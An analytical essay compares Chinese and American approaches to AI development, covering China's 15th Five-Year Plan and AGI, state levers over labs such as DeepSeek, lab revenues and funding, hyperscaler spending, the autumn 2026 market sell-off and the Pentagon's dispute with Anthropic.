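Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the 2017 reference does not count. Johnson quotes the 2017 wording, which contains the same Chinese term, but also writes that policy in those years avoided using it by name. The 2026 plan presents AGI as something for the country to explore, rather than as a topic for theorists, as in 2017.

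The main clause is 12 Chinese characters long. In EUCLERA's English version, planners are "actively" exploring these pathways, but the Chinese text has no word for "actively". The clause follows a list of technologies to encourage, including agents and embodied AI.

People who suspect a race can argue that China's leadership chooses its words carefully and would not have added AGI to a national plan without meaning to pursue it. They can also argue that local officials and labs will treat even a short clause as permission. Costigan instead concludes that officials consider AGI worth pursuing but not urgent, because it appears in the five-year plan but not in that year's government work report. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) finds no near-term timeline in the wording and no confidence in any one route.

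The cautious readings are better supported because planners attached no deadline, budget or responsible ministry to the clause. They were far more specific about other technologies in the same document, setting targets of 500,000 advanced 5G base stations and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power. Researchers can still cite the clause in grant applications, and officials can cite it when approving them.

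Commentators have paid little attention to the entry on brain science, although its verb, "build", is stronger than the one in the clause Costigan calls as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI. But the system to be built appears at the end of an entry mostly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model architecture, algorithms and safety, and does not mention general intelligence. If planners wanted to match the American labs, which are pursuing AGI mainly with large models, brain science would be an odd place to put the project.

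### Company leaders and officials

Chinese company leaders are much less cautious. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said AGI is a certainty and has called artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, the "ultimate goal". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI.

Johnson takes Wu's statement as a sign that the Party and government now see general intelligence as attainable and necessary. An executive's speech is poor evidence of that, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and bold predictions about AI can help it win customers and investors. It is safer to conclude that the authorities tolerate such ambitions, since they have shown that they can stop a technology company when they object to its plans. Costigan thinks companies understand that their leaders are free to talk about AGI, but that officials do not want chasing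 it to become China's only approach.

Officials were more reserved in the second half of 2026. In July, Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The question suggests that Xi takes advanced AI seriously, but it came in a speech about global governance and did not commit China to building such machines.

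The clearest recent support for frontier research came from the industry ministry in August. Vice-minister Xin Guobin promised to let applications lead innovation, according to *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (Zhao and Zhou, 2026). But the ministry also backed high-end training chips and research into brain-inspired intelligence and world models, which predict how an environment will change. This work goes beyond putting existing models into factories and may take years to produce results.

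In September the American account of a state visit used the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson did not adopt the term but said that China respected the American choice and that AI's progress was an ongoing process (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

In November the planners again emphasized everyday uses. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that practical applications would drive technical innovation, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全"人工智能+"政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). The priorities are jobs that are dangerous, dirty, tiring, complicated or difficult, such as mining, working at height and disaster relief. Ten days later the state broadcaster CCTV repeated the message in *"十五五"时期我国将深化拓展"人工智能+"行动* (2026), and neither report mentions AGI.

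### The deployment-first reply

Those who think China puts deployment first also dispute the direction in which Chinese policy has changed. Johnson describes AGI rising steadily from a distant research aim to an explicit policy goal. aisafetychina finds that the 2021 plan treated AI mainly as frontier science, whereas the 2026 plan centres on productive use. If so, official emphasis moved towards ordinary applications while competition with the United States was intensifying.

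Even martial language in China's AI policy can refer to applying AI in industry. In October 2025 the Party called on the country to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The legislature kept the phrase in the final plan.

This reply weakens the claim about AGI more than the wider view about leadership. A government can try to overtake a rival by using AI more widely, making its factories more competitive and supplying models to other countries, and it can want domestically made chips for all of these purposes. So China may be competing hard with the United States without racing to AGI, and the documents fit that reading better than Johnson's.

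### Evidence that could separate the two views

State money for a very large training cluster would be one of the clearest signs of a race, especially if the cluster had no near-term economic use. So far the plan provides only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" clusters. China's total computing capacity is a poor guide to whether it is racing. The industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in August 2026, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, which in theory could complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 46 minutes. In practice the chips are spread across many data centres and used for other work, so the relevant figure is the number of chips officials set aside for one project.

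If officials reserved the best chips for one or two frontier labs, at the expense of hospitals and factories, that would also support the leadership view. The plan currently suggests otherwise, since it supports compute leasing and cheaper access for small firms. An order to keep the best models secret would be another sign of rivalry. A company's own decision to stop publishing its models would be weaker evidence, because it might just want to charge for them.

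In October 2026, the State Council asked for caution in adopting AI in industries with many workers. This request fits the leadership view slightly better than the demographic one, since officials can slow adoption in those industries and still fund chips, military systems and research.

The demographic view would be stronger if China's AI spending followed population ageing. For example, Beijing might give the most AI money to the provinces losing workers fastest, or fund care robots ahead of chips for training AI when money was short. The view would also be stronger if Beijing dropped its preference for Chinese chips wherever foreign ones would bring AI into short-staffed workplaces sooner.

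## The view that Chinese companies lead and the state follows

The demographic and leadership views both start with what the government wants. According to a third view, private firms produced China's best models as they competed for users, researchers and capital, and officials endorsed those models once they had succeeded. In this view, officials still regulate the firms and buy from them, but founders choose what to build.

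The state's earlier bets on AI support this view. According to Singer and Sheehan, policymakers at the time of the 2017 plan thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. Chinese companies did well at these, and three of them (SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk) came to dominate the world market for facial recognition. But officials had not foreseen what generative models could do, and in 2022 ChatGPT showed that the country had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the labs that did most to catch up, were founded only in 2023. Many of China's best AI specialists also developed their skills after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at private companies, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

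The state did help these companies. Its regulation and censorship kept major Western competitors out of the Chinese market, which let domestic technology firms grow quickly. State universities also trained many of their founders and staff.

### How officials came to embrace DeepSeek

DeepSeek's history fits this view best. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside investment until June 2026. He could therefore pursue general intelligence for three years without satisfying venture or state investors.

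In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Singer and Sheehan consider comparable to the most advanced American models of the time. They write that the release seemed to surprise China's leaders. The leaders then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. Doctors began using DeepSeek's models to help plan treatments, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Private investors were more cautious, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 fell by almost half from a year earlier.

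However, the state did more than follow companies. Officials introduced AI Plus ten months before R1 was released, so the wish to spread AI through the economy came from them, and companies showed them which models were worth spreading. Singer and Sheehan still described AI Plus in July 2025 as a rallying cry that gave ministries no specific duties.

DeepSeek's first funding round, in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. There had been speculation that the state's main chip investment fund would lead the round. Liang told the other investors that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

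State investors supplied only 2% of that round, but the national AI fund got better terms than any other outside investor. The others had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless the company listed sooner. These details come from Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

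The state's share rose to 27% in DeepSeek's second funding round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life took part. DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through for ordinary business reasons. Nvidia servers were becoming more expensive, and the company wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

According to company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, second-round investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek. If they all paid the same price per share, the state investors among them own about 4.7% of the company (0.27 × 0.173). The national AI fund's first-round stake adds about 0.2 percentage points. A stake of around 5% would not give state investors voting control of DeepSeek, though the government has other ways to influence the company.

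### Owners, revenue and listings

Alibaba is much older and larger than DeepSeek, has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and can pay for its Qwen models out of its retail and cloud businesses. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are more like DeepSeek, and all three depend on investors.

| Company | Main owners and backers | Listing | Annualised revenue in 2026 | Value in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
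| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, the battery maker CATL; state investors about 5% | None | Not disclosed | $92 billion (November) |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, venture funds; state-owned China Mobile | Planned for Hong Kong in early 2027 | $300 million (June) | $50 billion (October) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Public shareholders; city-owned investors bought in before the listing | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $1.6 billion (August) | $66 billion (September) |
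| MiniMax | Public shareholders | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Over $800 million (August) | About $13 billion (August) |

*Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), by China Money Network, lists Moonshot's backers. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives its revenue, and *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (Kitson, 2026) gives its valuation and listing date. The value given for MiniMax is its late-August share price multiplied by its number of shares in June, so it leaves out any shares issued since then.

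Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which makes a fast-growing company's yearly revenue look higher than it is. Zhipu's annualised revenue of $1.6 billion, reported in The Paper's *港股大模型"双雄"上半年成绩单* (2026), implies about $133 million in August alone. Its revenue for the whole first half of the year was only $142 million, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*.

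Neither listed start-up is close to making a profit. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu lost 2.1 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million, and MiniMax lost $358 million on revenue of $117 million. Both net losses were smaller than a year earlier. But adjusted losses, which exclude some accounting items, grew by 12% at Zhipu and 111% at MiniMax, according to Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). In July, MiniMax sought about $2 billion more from investors through shares and convertible bonds, mainly to fund computing and model development, according to Hsiao's *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (2026).

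Investors can also change their minds quickly. Zhipu's market value first passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, with its shares at HK$2,410, according to National Business Daily's *跻身"万亿俱乐部"* (2026). By 1 September the shares were trading at about half that price.

Zhipu and MiniMax have to persuade buyers who have no reason to care about Beijing's plans, which supports the company-led view. In the first half of 2025, 85% of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own servers, a business aimed at large organisations. A year later that share was 14%, and most revenue came from developers and companies that pay by the token to use its models over the internet. MiniMax earned 61% of its first-half revenue outside China, as Yicai Global reported in *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss*.

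### Why the labs publish their models

Publishing a model's parameters helps a little-known company find users. Developers can try the model without signing a contract, and some later pay its maker for a faster or more convenient service. Other developers also improve the model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and the gains were largest among small models.

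A lab short of chips has another reason to publish its models, because other companies can then run them on their own chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so most users need someone else to run the model for them. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and by September the company was discussing revenue-sharing agreements under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host the model. Alibaba can benefit more directly, since customers who choose a free Qwen model may rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

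Open weights also help Chinese companies attract foreign customers. A business that does not want to send its data to a Chinese company can run the model on its own machines and can keep its copy if the maker changes its prices or withdraws the service.

Chinese officials supported open source before any of these labs existed. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, which encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and to the 2021 five-year plan, which promoted open-source communities. In its 2025 AI Plus guidance, the State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and Xi endorsed open-source development in a speech in July 2026. But the early policies dealt mostly with software, and Zhipu and Moonshot published only some of their models before moving to a more open strategy. The companies later worked out how to apply the state's general support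 for open source to language models.

American policy may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use open models. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy events, including new chip controls. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This fits the idea that Chinese developers turn to open models when foreign technology looks less secure. It is weaker evidence that the policies caused the increase, because a popular Chinese release in the same weeks could have had a similar effect.

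The Chinese state has not required AI labs to make their models open. Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 five-year plan leaves labs such as Alibaba free to keep models closed.

### The levers officials hold

Chinese officials have several ways to stop or redirect companies. They would have little power to do so if companies simply led and the state followed.

Registration is the most routine state control. The Cyberspace Administration registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, so it does not keep many products off the market. But in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the government would oversee transfers of the models themselves. Days after the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration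 to publish models and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) had already reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible limits.

Content rules affect what models can tell people in China. Teams from the Cyberspace Administration have audited companies' models, focusing on their answers about politically sensitive subjects. Earlier rules, from 2022, had mixed results. Platforms added a switch for turning off algorithmic recommendations, but the demand that they "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot gives a wrong answer to one person at a time, whereas millions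 can see a viral post.

Private firms with enough Party members are supposed to have a Party organisation, but there is little public evidence of one changing an AI lab's research. The state's influence through board seats is easier to document. In 2021 a state-controlled company took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and one of its three board seats, which gave the state far more say than its shareholding alone would have.

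Officials have tightened control most visibly over people. In 2025, some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, told headhunters not to approach its staff. In 2026, the government restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, InternetUA reports. New exit rules give the authorities a formal power to stop engineers and founders from leaving, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026).

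Founders are also losing some of their freedom to choose investors and buyers. Zhejiang officials reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. Moonshot had to replace its offshore holding company with a mainland Chinese one before filing to list in Hong Kong. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links that change to new rules from Chinese regulators.

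The effect of official guidance on chips is less certain. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A year later Zhipu was running its models on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, and MiniMax was preparing a large domestic cluster. Official pressure may have contributed, but so may the shortage of foreign chips. DeepSeek's reasons for raising more money suggest that Chinese labs still want Nvidia's best hardware, even at very high prices.

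Finally, companies remember the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. Regulators fined Alibaba, halted Ant Group's listing, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. They destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. Relations have since improved. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, attended Xi's meeting with business leaders in February 2025. Singer and Sheehan still expect AI companies to be wary of departing from unwritten Party norms. That caution is hard to measure because executives rarely announce that they dropped a plan for fear of regulators.

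The state also scrutinises companies it favours. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model.

### The plan's chapter on enterprises

Chinese planners say they want companies to lead. Chapter 10 of the 15th Five-Year Plan is about strengthening companies' position as the main innovators, a goal the previous plan mentioned only briefly. Ben Murphy, a translation manager at Georgetown University who contributed to the DigiChina forum, reads the change as a tacit admission of failure. State universities and institutes produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and their researchers often have little contact with the companies that could sell the results. Murphy thinks the greater emphasis means this problem is getting worse.

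That last step goes further than the evidence. Planners may have given companies a whole chapter because DeepSeek and others had shown what private labs could do. The general problem is also less obvious in AI than in most fields, since private firms produce the leading models and Zhipu grew out of a university.

The chapter's practical promises mostly concern work that the state pays for. On state-funded projects, leading companies are to have more freedom to choose technical methods, partners and how money is spent. They are also to have more say in national decisions about major research. Companies would need such promises only if officials had been making many of those choices. A lab that pays for its own research already makes those choices itself. Murphy also notes that the planners leave much open, including who would decide which companies receive data from publicly funded research.

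### What companies decide for themselves

Chinese labs appear to have the most freedom over research, products and prices. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, says the company allocates computing power according to business needs and expected returns, and gives text models about four times the training resources of video models. DeepSeek put research ahead of revenue with no apparent objection from officials. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu described similar priorities to investors in July 2026. The labs also choose most of their customers and, within limits, their Chinese investors.

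Chinese companies have much less freedom over foreign ownership, corporate structure, the movements of senior staff and their models' answers on politically sensitive topics. They have some say in which chips they buy, but American export controls and Chinese officials both limit their options.

The third view therefore explains where the models came from better than it explains who controls the companies now. DeepSeek faced its closest supervision after it had succeeded, which suggests that a lab loses some independence as officials come to see it as a national asset. Labs may next lose control over whether to publish open weights, the practice that won them users abroad. If the proposed export controls take effect, they will need the government's consent to do so.

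## The case for company-led development, as practised in the United States

American labs mostly decide for themselves what to publish, whom to hire and whose money to take. Supporters of company-led development think this freedom produces better AI sooner than state direction can. They argue that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that when a company guesses wrong, its investors lose money rather than the public.

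### Why leave the direction to firms

In 2017, neither Chinese planners nor most American executives foresaw generative models. But the United States needed only one company to try the idea, and once OpenAI had shown that it worked, others could copy it. If each approach has an independent 20% chance of success, five companies trying different approaches have a 67% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% for a planner who backs only one. The advantage shrinks when companies try similar approaches, and the leading American labs have all bet heavily on large models trained with ever more compute.

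OpenAI and Anthropic differed more in their commercial strategies. OpenAI built its early revenue on consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, while Anthropic concentrated on businesses and programmers. A planner choosing a national champion in 2023 would very likely have picked OpenAI, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

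Investors can then put very large sums into a company that is doing well. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By comparison, DeepSeek's two funding rounds, which were very large for a Chinese lab, raised about $23 billion in total.

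Companies can also drop a failure quickly. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Within months, Meta had put its AI research under a new division and hired researchers from rivals on very high pay. It has since moved on to a new family of models called Muse. Officials who had launched a national programme would probably have taken longer to admit that it had gone wrong. But pressure from investors had little to do with Meta's response, since its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes.

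Researchers benefit from the same freedom. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, and California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that would stop an employee from doing so. DeepSeek's employees, by contrast, have reportedly had to hand in their passports. American companies also recruit many of their AI researchers from abroad, so they depend on immigration policy. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers.

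The arguments for company-led development are stronger on money and personal freedom than on competition. China has at least as many companies building large models as the United States, and they compete fiercely on price. Companies also cannot pass the laws that some products need. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina forum, notes that by March 2026 robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial services in only six. American companies such as Waymo had begun experimenting years earlier. Zhang thinks China's hierarchy lets it coordinate legislation, permits and local trials faster once it has decided that an industry matters.

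### From investors' money to the next model

A lab has to pay for training before it earns revenue, so it first needs investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

An AI lab can rent compute at short notice or commit to it years ahead for a lower price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed more compute than it had reserved and used $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this was the main reason the company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. The company also booked $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations.

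Such costs give labs a strong reason to commit early. By the start of November, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly all of it was for compute and infrastructure. The payments are spread over roughly two decades, and the company expects its revenue to grow, but it would still owe much of the money if customers lost interest.

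AI labs earn revenue from subscriptions, developers who pay by the token, and businesses that automate work. A subscriber pays a fixed fee, so heavy use raises the lab's costs without raising its income. A business that uses AI agents for programming or paperwork usually pays by usage, so its bill can grow even if it hires no one. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic in the year to September. Customers who were already buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

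Customers can also switch to a competitor with a better model. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, after it released new models, cut prices sharply and put more effort into agents. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% over the same period. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several recent Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also faced price competition, and lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

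| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating result after companies' adjustments | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted results leave out costs such as shares given to employees. The revenue gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

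OpenAI is the more expensive bet. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. A July presentation put its total cash shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion.

Published figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss differ widely. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* puts the loss at $21 billion, while Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts it at about $38.5 billion. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion leaves $21 billion, so the smaller figure is the loss from running the business. The larger one must include other items, such as changes in the value of financial contracts.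 Either way, investors paid for well over half of what OpenAI spent.

### Aims beyond profit

The founders of these labs also want to build AGI, and some expect it soon. In early 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a near-term thing", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted something equivalent within 12 to 24 months. Such forecasts help raise money. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, observes that lab leaders can gain whether or not they meet their own AGI deadlines.

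Company structure is better evidence of what founders want, because investors give up something to accept it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Business partners that have invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company.

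Buyers of Anthropic's shares therefore cannot vote out its leaders, even if they all agree. This protects aims other than profit but weakens the investor discipline that supporters of company-led development value. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will constrain the leaders much either, since the founders and employees together can overrule it.

A founder would buy more compute whether they cared only about AGI or only about market share. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

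### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Three of them raised their 2026 plans during the year, and Microsoft's latest figure is well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

| Company | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
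|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures. Amazon's spending includes warehouses and other parts of its retail business. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion in 2027.

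The hyperscalers have a more ordinary motive than the labs. They expect demand for rented computing to keep growing. Amazon told investors that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence from Amazon or Google.

They also need customers soon, because computers age quickly. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If nearly all of its $51.4 billion investment was in technical infrastructure, that equipment cost about $33 billion, and Google must earn roughly $5.6 billion a year to recover that, before paying for electricity or staff.

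The four companies used to pay for most of this out of their profits, but their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. They are filling the gap with debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

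Some of the borrowing is harder to see. Meta is paying 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are to supply the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the buildings once they are ready in 2028 and 2029.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors grew nervous in the autumn. On 14 September the Nasdaq share index fell 147 points, roughly half a percent, in response to executives' calls for slower AI development (CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). In late October it fell by more than 600 points after poor results from Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Intel (CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*).

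The worst day was 5 November, just after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% during the day. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, rose to a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. The Nasdaq had not recovered by 4 December.

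Even so, investors kept funding AI, and they favoured some companies over others. Anthropic completed its record share sale two weeks after the crash. OpenAI, whose losses are far larger, was still struggling in December to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Anthropic was then worth about $1.4 trillion on the stock market. "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times, as Dina reports. Supporters of company-led development would hope to see money move like this to the lab that spends it better.

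The hyperscalers have shown less restraint. In October they lowered their combined spending plans for 2026 only slightly, and that was because Microsoft's suppliers were late delivering capacity. They set those plans before the worst of the fall in share prices, though, so any cuts would show up in their spending for 2027.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, raises a different problem. The Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread. "Circular" means that companies are often one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, Google could lose a large customer and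 part of the value of its investment.

The Bank found that market swings had so far spread little and that AI investment had supported global growth, so its warning is about a possible crisis. The warning still weakens the argument that investors alone bear the risk, because a crash that spread to banks and pension funds would hurt people who never chose to invest in AI. After OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's debt, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, though a later administration could decide otherwise.

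### How Washington steers

The federal government has no equivalent of AI Plus and sets no targets for how many people should use AI, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and extend American influence abroad. Trump signed three executive orders to go with it. They called for federal agencies to issue permits for data centres faster, support exports of American AI, and buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

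The last order shows how the federal government can influence a product through purchasing. The government cannot easily dictate a chatbot's answers to the public, but it can refuse to buy one whose answers it considers biased. China's internet regulator has much more direct power because it can block the public from using a chatbot.

Federal contracts are small beside the labs' other income. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The maximum total of $800 million would equal about 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The government matters more because it grants permits and security clearances, can cause the labs legal trouble, and decides which foreign customers can buy advanced chips.

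The US government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, paying mainly with grants it had already awarded to the company. Later that year the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking. The Intel stake is far larger than the Chinese state's 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, but it gives less influence, because Washington took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

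The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has been the hardest test of government power so far. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence work.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still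 stood in mid-November.

A future administration could use the same argument against any supplier whose terms it disliked, because every lab can change its models through updates. The label's effect is limited, however. Anthropic can lose defence business because of it, but the company still sells to thousands of private customers.

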